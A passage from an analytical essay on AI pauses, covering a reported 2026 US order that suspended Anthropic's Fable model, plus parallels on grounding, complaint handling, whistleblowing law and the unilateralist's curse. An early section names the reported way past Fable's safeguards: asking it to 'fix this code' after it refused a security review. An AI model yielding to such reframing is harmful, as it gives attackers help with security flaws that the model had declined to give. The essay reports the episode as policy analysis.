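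On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials about a report in which its researchers had got round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Accounts of the following day differ. An official told Axios that the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat.

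The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Willison (2026), a programmer, was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters saw a copy. According to its report, carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter's legal grounds are a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Both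 grounds are doubtful here because the department had advised for years that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever that person was. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. It took effect at once and threatened criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the only way to be sure of excluding every foreign national was to exclude everyone.

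The order was therefore too wide in two ways. Officials feared a few hostile intelligence services but restricted every foreign national, including those of allied countries. They also divided users by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't see. If they had asked the company which groups it could separate, they might have settled for a restriction it could apply, such as limiting access to a list of approved organisations. Mythos eventually came back under such a list.

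### What each side said about the evidence

Both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had found a way past a safeguard, but they disagreed about how serious it was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. Forrester's *Total Recall* describes the technique as asking the model to "fix this code" after it had refused to review the same code for security problems.

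Anthropic then tested other models and, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable did little to limit what attackers could do. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but others supported its position. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the response was far out of proportion, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

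There was still a reasonable case for a short halt. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so an easy way round them could be serious. On 12 June, officials couldn't know whether this technique was an isolated case or the first of many. Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, argues that there was no real bypass, yet still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down. These reasons support a halt long enough to test the technique on other models, which probably means days, but they are a poor argument for keeping Americans and allies out for 18 days.

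Outsiders couldn't settle the dispute. Krikorian complains in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the government published no threshold or technical finding and offered no independent review. The complaint is accurate, though he had a stake in the models' return as chief technology officer of Mozilla, which had used an earlier Mythos model to fix 271 bugs in its Firefox browser.

### How the models came back

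The less restricted model, Mythos, returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick cleared it for roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, by Quartz's (2026) estimate, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. This makes sense because those users were few and the government knew who they were. The letter also mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on release standards but, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), did not elaborate.

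Fable needed a fix that would work for the general public. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did think the old safeguards were that strong, the order is harder to justify, but Anthropic is the only source for this.

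Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick announced the decision in a post on X, while Anthropic published a long account of the incident, the fix and its drawbacks.

The restart doesn't show who was right. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic should have moved to fix the problem or pause access itself, and the company did produce a fix in under three weeks, which lends that view some support. But the fix blocks something that Anthropic says was never dangerous, and programmers get more refusals as a result.

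### Effects on customers, governments and the regulator

Customers seem to have returned to the company quickly. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (Hammond, 2026), a Financial Times article, reports that revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses business payments data, found that 43.5 per cent of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points in a month.

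Fable itself did less well. It accounted for 11.4 per cent of businesses' spending on Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 23 per cent of spending on OpenAI's. Ramp blames the price, since Fable cost about twice as much as Sol. Ramp's chief economist also told Hammond that rules on keeping customers' data had put companies off. (Hammond says the Trump administration imposed those rules, but Anthropic had described 30-day retention as its own policy.) Fear of another withdrawal could produce the same pattern, with companies staying with Anthropic but not building on Fable, though analysts and investors thought political risk mattered less than price and performance.

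None of these figures isolates the effect of the suspension. Ramp's data also cover only US businesses, and foreign ones had more reason to worry. The suspension came three days after release, and Forrester notes that most large companies had not yet built Fable into their systems by then. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies had relied on for a year could do far more damage.

The evidence about foreign governments is mostly commentary. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The Decoder reports that the European Commission warned against discrimination in such measures. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that the episode gave Brussels a new incentive to reduce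 its dependence on American AI. But Europeans were already trying to do that, and Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* describes businesses resisting buying from local suppliers. These statements show alarm, but they don't show that anyone changed supplier because of the order.

Evidence about confidence in the regulator is no better. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies, and that Keith Self, a Republican, suggested Congress examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. Answering another member, Kessler said AI companies now knew the bureau had tools to use against those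 that did not cooperate.

He may be right that companies will cooperate more, but fearing an order is different from trusting officials to hear an objection fairly and in time. Officials had also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the June executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), although the order made review voluntary. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Other developers could reasonably conclude that telling officials about a release and hearing no objection does not protect them.

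### The 737 MAX and Cruise

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, was broader and longer than the Fable pause, but its ending was much clearer. The US regulator let aircraft already in the air finish their journeys and grounded the rest. As Perez recounts, airlines could fly the MAX again once there was proof that the risk had gone, not on a set date or when the accident investigations ended. The fault lay in how flight software interacted with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process, so the remedy included new software, new training and recertification. In November 2020, the regulator published a list of work that each aircraft needed "before further flight".

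Airlines went back to the aircraft. Boeing reported delivering 580 aircraft of the 737 family in 2018, 127 in 2019, 43 in 2020, 263 in 2021 and 387 in 2022. Deliveries are a poor measure of trust because the pandemic reduced demand in 2020, airlines had already signed contracts and had few alternatives, and most passengers choose a fare and a departure time without checking the type of plane.

Foreign regulators had usually accepted the US regulator's judgement on American aircraft, but China and Europe grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before it did. Europe's regulator did its own review before clearing the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. Trade disputes may explain part of China's delay, but the sequence suggests that the US regulator lost some standing by acting last.

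Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, never recovered from a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The designers had meant pulling over to put the car in a safer state, but it caused part of her injury. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The state set no end date but told the company what it had to do to apply for reinstatement.

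The state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, and in 2024 the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report. By then, Cruise had halted its driverless cars nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, before the driverless service had returned.

People kept using driverless taxis. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, said its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 100,000 in August, with San Francisco among its main markets. Waymo was adding cars and customers anyway, so its growth doesn't measure how many people the accident put off. General Motors also had financial reasons to leave a costly business. Still, the two cases suggest that a stop need not ruin trust in a technology, and that a company that hides part of what happened makes it much harder for regulators to approve a restart.

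### The drilling moratorium

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the suspension because it treated all rigs alike, and called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", even though it had an end date. When the government issued a second order with the same effect, he found it in contempt and awarded the companies that had sued more than $500,000 in legal fees. An appeal court reversed the contempt finding because his ruling had covered only the first order. The government's weak justification therefore led to a defeat in court and some embarrassment, but did not end the suspension.

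The second order ended in October 2010, but regulators did not approve the first new deepwater well until late February 2011. Companies had to satisfy new safety rules and officials needed time to process applications, so for rig owners paying crews to wait, the pause lasted until a permit arrived.

Perez cites an estimate by Amanda Hale that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs and that deepwater permits fell by about 71 per cent. The oil spill also did great economic damage, so it is hard to say how many of those job losses the moratorium caused. A rule that let each rig resume after passing an inspection would have kept the unsafe rigs shut with less economic harm.

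### Recognising a bad pause

Comparing a pause with the hazard makes it easy to see whether the pause is too wide. If a finance manager halts 400 payments because of a fault that affects six, he should be able to explain why he can't halt only those six. He may not yet know which records a fraudster changed, which is a good reason in the first few hours but a weak one after several days.

Another bad sign is that nobody can state the conditions for restarting. An employee can test this by asking the manager and the engineer separately what has to happen before the system restarts. If the answer is "a successful rerun and 300 correct payments", everyone knows what to work on, whereas "when we're comfortable" could mean next week or never. Anthropic's customers had no statement of such conditions. Fifteen days into the withdrawal, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported from unnamed sources that Fable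 would probably return soon.

Users who learn of a pause from the press have reason to wonder what else the company hasn't told them. Axios was also first to report the original letter. Anthropic could hardly have warned customers well in advance, but it published a statement that evening, and the error message Willison received linked to it.

The same message told him to use Opus 4.8. This part of the Fable pause went well, because most users had a working fallback that needed no setup. Defenders who needed the full abilities of Mythos had no equivalent, at least from Anthropic. A deployer can find out which group it belongs to by running its most important tasks on the fallback for a day before a pause forces it to switch.

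## What slow answers do to confidence in official channels

A company that has paused its agent has already accepted that something may be wrong, but someone who objects to an agent that is still running has to wait for the company to accept this. Suppose the wholesaler's agent keeps rejecting a small supplier's invoices because it misreads his delivery notes. He complains on a Monday. By Friday he has heard nothing, and the agent has rejected two more invoices.

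### Fair treatment and delay

Psychologists who study procedural justice examine how people judge the way an authority reaches a decision, separately from whether they like the result. Tom Tyler and Allan Lind did much of the early work, often by interviewing people who had dealt with courts or the police. In an article for Court Review's *Special Issue on Procedural Fairness*, Tyler lists four things that matter to people: a chance to give their side, a neutral decision-maker, respectful treatment, and signs that the authority sincerely wants to be fair. The American Judges Association's *Procedural Fairness and Public Satisfaction* concludes that most people care more about how a court treats them than about winning.

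Speed isn't on Tyler's list, so if he is right, a delay damages confidence mainly through what people infer from it. A supplier who loses after a three-week wait may still think the process was fair if someone who had read his delivery notes called him first. If he gets a generic refusal within a minute, he will probably conclude that nobody listened. Silence is worse than losing in one respect, because a supplier who knows he has lost can appeal or stop delivering, while one who is still waiting may keep sending ovens to a customer that never pays.

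The best-known evidence on delay comes from *The Perception of Justice* (Lind, MacCoun and colleagues, 1989), which is based on interviews with 286 people involved in fairly small personal-injury cases in Virginia, Pennsylvania and Maryland. These litigants preferred trials and arbitration hearings to settlement conferences led by a judge, although trials have a reputation for being slow and expensive. The researchers concluded that courts would do more for people's sense of justice by changing the tone of proceedings than by cutting costs or delays. In the 1990 journal article *In the Eye of the Beholder*, they reported that litigants also thought trials and arbitration fairer than settlements between the two sides, apparently because their case was treated with more respect at a hearing.

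This doesn't show that delay is harmless. Litigants weren't randomly assigned to fast or slow cases, so the slow cases may have differed in other ways, such as the seriousness of the injury. The injuries had also happened before the cases began, and delay in court rarely makes an injury worse. The supplier's losses grow every week the agent keeps rejecting his invoices, so delay probably matters more to him than it did to those litigants.

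The effect of slow appeals against automated decisions is hard to study because slowness usually comes with other faults, such as a confusing form or a vague reason for the refusal. A survey of unhappy appellants can't separate the effect of the delay from the effects of these faults. A company could learn more by sending progress messages to a random half of the people waiting and comparing how the two groups rate the process before they hear the result. This would measure the effect of the messages without delaying anyone's answer for the experiment.

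### Showing people the work

Boston residents can report potholes and graffiti through a phone app. In *Surfacing the Submerged State*, Buell, Porter and Norton (2021) used the city's records to compare residents who received photographs of the city dealing with their requests with those who did not. Over the next 13 months, residents who received photographs sent in 60 per cent more requests and reported 38 per cent more types of problem. The effect was largest among people who had already found the city at least moderately responsive, so photographs seem less effective at making up for a bad service than at improving a decent one.

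In a second study, residents who used a website showing people's requests and the city's efforts to meet them became 14 per cent more trusting of the city government. Residents who also saw the growing backlog of unmet requests were no more or less trusting than those who saw neither the work nor the backlog. Admitting to a backlog may therefore do no harm, although it seems to cancel the benefit of showing the work. The evidence is weak because the study had only 125 participants for three versions of the website, according to the 2017 draft by Buell and colleagues. With about 42 people in each group, the study would miss a moderate effect of 0.4 standard deviations more than half the time.

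The website study comes closer than the court interviews to separating the effect of an explanation from that of service quality, because the city worked at the same speed whichever version people saw. The photographs are harder to interpret because they also showed people that the work was done. Neither study changed how long anyone waited. Buell and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which customers of travel and dating websites were more satisfied when the site showed its search in progress. Those customers had no grievance, so the results may not apply to complaints.

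How long people expected to wait matters too. *Unexpected waiting corrupts* (2024) links unexpectedly long waits to dishonest behaviour, and suggests that people compensate for the lost time by relaxing their moral standards about money. The researchers studied only waits that ended in some resolution, so the result doesn't depend on people fearing that they would never get an answer. They think an employee stuck waiting for a colleague's work could exaggerate her hours for the same reason. If so, a clerk who has waited longer than she expected for a reply about the agent might be more willing to split an invoice to avoid the approval threshold, even if she still trusts the complaints desk.

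In *Experimental evidence on the determinants of citizens' expectations*, people who saw a higher number expected a longer wait for a public service, even when the number was meaningless. A company that tells complainants how long an answer will take therefore partly determines how long a wait they will consider too long.

### Popular channels get slower

People use a channel more when they think it works, and this can make it slow again. MacCoun (2005) describes a New Jersey scheme that sent claims worth up to $15,000 to arbitration to reduce the number of trials. Officials expected cases to finish sooner, but an evaluation found that they took longer and that more of them ended in a hearing. Officials had assumed that litigants cared mainly about money, but many seem to have wanted somebody to hear them, and the scheme made a hearing easier to get.

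A standard formula for queues shows how sharply waits can rise. If complaints arrive at random at a rate of λ a day, and one desk can settle μ a day on average, with some taking much longer than others, the average time from complaint to answer is

1/(μ − λ) days.

Suppose the wholesaler's desk can settle ten complaints a day and receives six. The average answer takes 1/(10 − 6), or a quarter of a day. The company then starts explaining its decisions well, and complaints rise by 60 per cent, as requests did among the Boston residents who got photographs. The desk now receives 9.6 complaints a day, and the average answer takes 1/(10 − 9.6), or two and a half days, which is ten times as long even though the staff work at the same speed.

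A company that improves its complaints process should therefore plan for more complaints. A rise in complaints may not mean that the agent has got worse, since people may only have become more willing to report its errors.

### Whether staff go outside

Most staff who report a problem internally and hear nothing seem not to go to a regulator or a newspaper, which suggests that silence does not usually drive people out of official channels. PCaW's *Whistleblowing the inside story* draws on a British advice line that had helped more than 14,000 whistleblowers over 20 years, and the vast majority only ever raised their concern inside their organisation. This looks inconsistent with Beri and Baker's cases, in which more than 80 per cent of whistleblowers made their last report to an outsider.

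The difference probably comes from how the cases were chosen. Suppose 1,000 employees report a danger and get no answer, and 50 of them then go outside the organisation. Newspapers make five of the 50 famous. Someone who studies those five will find that all of them went outside, although only 5 per cent of the original group did. Callers to an advice line aren't typical either, because they were worried enough to ask for help, but they include people whose cases never made the news.

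Many people who witness wrongdoing never report it. In a 2026 survey for the New Zealand Ombudsman, 24 per cent of people said they had witnessed serious wrongdoing at work. Only 37 per cent of those had made a protected disclosure (a report covered by whistleblowing law), down from half in 2025. The fall could have many causes, but it fits Beri and Baker's finding that people often keep quiet when they doubt that anyone will act.

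Slower answers don't always reduce reporting. NAVEX, which sells software for handling internal reports, says its customers took a median of 35 days to close retaliation complaints in 2025, up from 32, while the number of these complaints rose. But staff may not notice an extra three days, and the extra complaints may have caused the slowdown. The figures also come from a vendor and cover only companies that chose to buy a reporting system.

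Testing whether slow replies push people to report outside the company would require comparing staff who got prompt replies with staff who got late ones or none, and allowing for differences in how serious and well founded their reports were. The figures above don't include that comparison. They suggest that most people who get no answer keep to internal channels or give up, while a few take their concerns outside. For a company that runs an AI agent, the lost warnings may do more harm than the leaks, because a clerk who gave up after her first report about duplicate payments went unanswered won't send a second when she notices a fraud.

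### Deadlines for repairing software

Security researchers have long dealt with companies that don't answer. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can tell its maker privately and keep quiet until the maker releases a fix. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let the maker decide how long the fix would take. According to Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

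Project Zero now gives each maker 90 days to repair a flaw. If the repair is ready in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, unless the maker commits to a repair within another 14 days. Between February 2015 and July 2025, the team closed 1,927 cases on these terms. Makers repaired 1,629 flaws within 90 days (85 per cent) and 238 in the two weeks after that (12 per cent). The other 60 became public without a repair.

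These are Google's own figures, and they lack a comparison group. Project Zero says that one maker's responses became 40 per cent faster over seven years, but other things could have sped them up. However, about a third of the repairs in its *Reporting Transparency* (2025) list, which covers flaws reported from June 2025, took longer than 90 days. Only four took longer than 104 days. The three slowest, at about 200 days, were to BigWave, a component of Google's own Pixel phones.

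In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, independent researchers Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. But The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted their data from 2001 to 2003 and questioned whether publicity speeds up patches, since publicly disclosed flaws seemed to go unpatched for longer. Both results could be true if people keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors patch those first. Private flaws would then be patched sooner, even though publicity speeds up the patch for any particular flaw. Arora and colleagues tried to account for this, which a simple plot doesn't do.

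A deadline also gives the person who found the flaw a reason to wait. He knows he can publish on a certain day, so he doesn't have to decide every week whether the maker is stalling. Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of making it. The announcement names the maker, the product and the date the 90 days expire, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). Customers can then see that a repair is due, and can see if the maker does nothing.

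AI is straining this arrangement because several people may now find the same flaw at once. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who agreed to keep a Linux flaw secret for five days. Others independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours, before any Linux distributor had a repair ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. In an April post to an Openwall mailing list (2026), a developer considered publishing some reports as soon as they arrive, reasoning that other people are probably finding the same flaws with the same AI service. Project Zero has nevertheless kept its 90-day deadline. Its *Reporting Transparency* (2026) list includes flaws it reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January.

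A deadline that both sides know in advance seems to get more answers than an open-ended request, and this probably applies to complaints about AI systems too, though the effect is probably not as large. Project Zero has Google behind it, and publication threatens a software maker's reputation with millions of customers. A supplier with seven unpaid invoices can't put similar pressure on the wholesaler, so his deadline has to come from a contract or a law.

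### Slow approval and unapproved AI tools

An employee who asks permission to use an AI tool is also relying on an official channel. If the IT department takes two months to reply, she can open a personal account in a minute instead. AI that staff use at work without their employer's approval is called shadow AI.

Unapproved use of AI at work is common. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people around the world, in which 44 per cent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61 per cent had avoided revealing that they used it. Fortune (2026) reports an MIT study in which staff at more than 90 per cent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, although only 40 per cent of the companies had official subscriptions. The gap suggests that many people used their own accounts because their employer didn't provide one.

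But people keep using their own tools after their company approves one. In a survey of 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries by the research firm Gartner, reported by Dynamic Business, 88 per cent of those with access to company AI in early 2026 also used personal tools for work, mainly to save time. If slow approval were the main cause, far fewer of them should be doing so, since their company had already approved a tool. Some may have been waiting for a better one, though.

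Company surveys point the same way but deserve more suspicion, because the companies have a commercial interest in the results. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) covers a survey by BlackFog, a security company, of 2,000 British and American employees. According to TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI risks rise*, 63 per cent of them thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if no approved option existed, and 60 per cent would accept the security risk to work faster or meet a deadline. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that up to a third of the 6,000 employees surveyed by Lenovo, a computer maker, used AI without oversight.

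None of these figures relates unapproved use to how long people waited for permission. Slow approval may be one cause, along with habit, better free tools and a dislike of asking. A company could learn more by comparing the dates of each request and reply with network logs showing when the employee began using the tool. If people who wait eight weeks start without permission much more often than people who wait one week, faster replies should help. If most start within two days of asking, hardly any approval process would be quick enough, and the company might do better to approve low-risk tools in advance.

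### Laws that put a clock on the reply

Whistleblowing law is one of the few areas of law that give an objector a right to an answer by a set date. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires companies with at least 50 workers to provide an internal channel for reporting breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, privacy and consumer protection. The European Union (2024) extended the directive's protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

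California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use the channel if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the state's law on frontier AI, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

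| | EU directive | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | Acknowledgement within seven days | No separate deadline |
| Later replies | Feedback within three months of the acknowledgement | A monthly update on the investigation and any action |
| Who else hears | An impartial person or department must follow up the report | Officers and directors see reports and responses every quarter, except those whom the report accuses |
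| Final deadline | None for solving the problem | None |
| Going to the authorities | Protected at any time | Protected at any time |
| Going public | Protected under certain conditions | Not covered |

"Feedback" under the directive requires the company to tell the person what it has done or plans to do, and why. The company doesn't have to finish that work within three months, so one that replied "we are investigating, and here is the reason for our approach" might comply while the agent continued to make the same mistake.

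The directive protects a person who goes public after reporting to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, if nobody has taken appropriate action within the time allowed. An unanswered internal report is not enough on its own. The authority has three months to give feedback, or six if it can justify the delay. A clerk who used both channels in turn could wait more than six months, during which the wholesaler's agent would make over 50,000 payments. She may go public sooner if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that reporting to the authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little.

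SB 53 provides for more frequent updates but sets no deadline after which an employee who has heard nothing gains another way to report. Employees can go to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority from the first day, but the law does not protect them for telling the public. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the law for excluding lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Employees outside the covered group keep the protections of California's general whistleblowing law.

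Neither law would help the supplier much. He is complaining that the agent misreads his delivery notes, which is annoying and expensive but probably doesn't breach the AI Act. He would get a deadline only if the company chose to give him one.

### A reply schedule

Suppose the wholesaler settles complaints about its agent in three working days on average. It might be tempted to promise an answer in three days. If a complaint is equally likely to be settled on any day, provided it is still open, the chance that it takes longer than T days is e^(−T/3). At three days this is 37 per cent, so the company would break its promise to more than a third of complainants. To keep the promise 95 per cent of the time, it needs

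T = 3 × ln 20 ≈ 9 working days.

Nine days is a long time for a small supplier to wait, so the company could have a clerk check his invoices by hand until it decides. If he sends four a week and each takes three minutes, the clerk would check about seven invoices in 21 minutes, which costs about $11 at $30 an hour. Suppose that he and the wholesaler will lose $1,000 in overdraft charges and late deliveries if he is right and the company does nothing. By the rule for deciding when to stop a system, the manual check is worthwhile if the chance that he is right exceeds 11/1,011, or about 1 per cent, a standard that almost any coherent complaint meets.

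The whole schedule might look like this:

| Working day | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Tells the supplier who is dealing with his complaint and when that person will decide |
| 1 | Starts checking his invoices by hand and tells him so |
| 5 | If the complaint is still open, tells him what it has checked and what remains |
| 9 | Gives its decision, with reasons that refer to his documents |
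| 10 | If it hasn't decided, passes the complaint to the finance manager, who has two days, and reminds the supplier that he can go to the mediator named in his contract |

The first message could be short: "Thank you for your complaint about invoice 4471. Ruth Okafor will decide by 19 June. From tomorrow, a clerk will check your invoices by hand. If you haven't heard by the 19th, please write to the finance manager or to the mediator named in your contract." Software could send this message automatically, but it can't commit Ruth Okafor to the deadline, so she should know that the message names her.

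The message on day five should describe work that somebody has done, such as "We have compared six of your delivery notes with the agent's records and found two misread dates." The supplier then knows that a person has looked. If he receives only "Your complaint is important to us", he may conclude that there was no progress to report.

If the company hasn't decided by the end of day nine, the hand checks continue, but the supplier doesn't automatically win. This protects the supplier from the company's slowness and gives a fraudster little to gain by overloading the desk. The mediator can also use the company's record of what it has already checked.

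The same steps would suit a clerk who reports that the agent is paying suspicious accounts, but they need to be much faster. As an interim measure, the company might block payments to new accounts within the hour. If it misses a deadline, the report might go to the audit committee, and then to a regulator if it concerns a breach of the law. The seven days and three months in the EU directive are upper limits, and a company that treated them as targets would leave a fraud running for three months.

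### Whether deadlines reward threats

Letting people report outside the company when a deadline expires might encourage them to make threats. An employee with a weak case could say, "Promote me or I'll go to the regulator in June," and a nervous manager might give in. Public accusations can also do lasting damage before anyone has checked them. The Council of the EU (2019) cited preventing unjustified reputational damage as one reason to encourage staff to report internally first.

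There is some evidence that deadlines favour people who can enforce them. Project Zero acknowledges that some software makers have put its reports ahead of those without deadlines. At the wholesaler, a large supplier with a lawyer might get an answer in two days while a small one waits a month. The remedy is to answer everyone by the same deadline, with enough staff to meet it, so that nobody gets a faster answer by making threats.

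If the supplier can go to the mediator only when the company fails to answer, the company can prevent this by answering on time, even if the answer is no. A supplier with a weak case then gains little from a threat, since he will get a prompt and well-explained refusal. Under Project Zero's rules, by contrast, the team publishes the details of a flaw if the maker refuses to repair it. This gives the team more power, which is easier to defend when the people at risk are the maker's customers and have no other way to learn about the flaw.

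The EU directive lies between these two designs. A whistleblower can be protected even if the company replied on time, because an inadequate response also counts as a failure to take appropriate action. This stops companies from preventing protection by sending an empty letter, but it leaves both sides unsure what is adequate until a court decides, and the whistleblower bears much of that risk. To limit abuse, the directive also requires people to have reasonable grounds to believe what they report is true, and requires countries to penalise those who knowingly report or publish false information.

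A sincere employee can be wrong, and a newspaper accusation may harm a company that did nothing improper. An outside body that hears the case in confidence reduces this risk, which is a good reason to go to a mediator or regulator next and to publish only if that body fails to act or the danger is urgent. The company can reduce the risk further by answering the employee, who is less likely to publish a mistake after seeing its evidence.

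## Whether compulsory waiting deters people from acting alone

A supplier who complains about the invoice agent has to wait for someone else to act, whereas the treasurer who wants to raise the agent's payment limit could do it herself if a two-day rule or a colleague's hold didn't stop her. She may use the time to reconsider, or she may borrow a colleague's login and raise the limit immediately. The more people there are in her position, the more likely it is that at least one will lose patience and bypass the wait.

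### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859, Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia and released them, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have done the same. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use his story to illustrate a general problem. When any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the person who takes it is usually the one with the highest opinion of it. If the action is harmful, that person has misjudged it the most. The group therefore acts too often, even if nobody is selfish and people's judgements are right on average.

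In their model, each person's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead. If p is the chance that one person wrongly goes ahead, the chance that at least one of N people does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose ten researchers each know how to remove the safeguards from a widely used AI model, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. If each has a 5 per cent chance of publishing it anyway, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If a compulsory wait halves each researcher's chance, the chance that someone publishes falls to 22 per cent, but if the wait annoys them and raises each chance to 8 per cent, it rises to 57 per cent. These figures assume that the researchers decide independently. If they read the same news and tend to reach the same conclusions, the chance that someone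 publishes is lower.

In this model, a wait makes publication less likely only if the researchers use it to improve their estimates. A researcher with a 5 per cent chance of publishing does so only if she overestimates the value by more than about 1.6 standard deviations. If each of the ten makes a second, independent estimate as good as the first and acts on the average of the two, typical errors shrink by a factor of √2. Each person's chance of publishing then falls to about 1 per cent, and the chance that anyone publishes falls from 40 per cent to about 10 per cent. If they pool their original estimates instead, the chance that anyone publishes is practically zero. If nobody learns anything during the wait, that chance stays at 40 per cent and publication is only postponed.

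Pooling information isn't always possible. People may not know who else could act, and sharing the details may itself be the harm. They may also still disagree after a full discussion. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose that people in this position hold back to some extent, for example by accepting a majority vote or an existing law while keeping their own opinion. They could also demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, a person who alone can act should go ahead on any positive estimate of the action's value, but if four people can act, each should do so only if her estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, points out that the curse doesn't afflict every group, because people who allow for it can largely avoid it.

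The more people who can veto an action, the more likely it is that someone will wrongly block it. If ten managers can each hold a payment, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a good one, a good payment will be held about 40 per cent of the time. An absolute veto would leave the supplier unpaid, while a suspensive veto would only delay the payment. A company that lets many people object therefore has a good reason to make their holds temporary.

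*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, defends acting alone, and history offers some support. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that a fair vote on the leak might have included the public. A wait with an end date is a compromise, because it gives a dissenter's colleagues time to change her mind but leaves her free to act if they can't.

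### Waiting to buy a handgun

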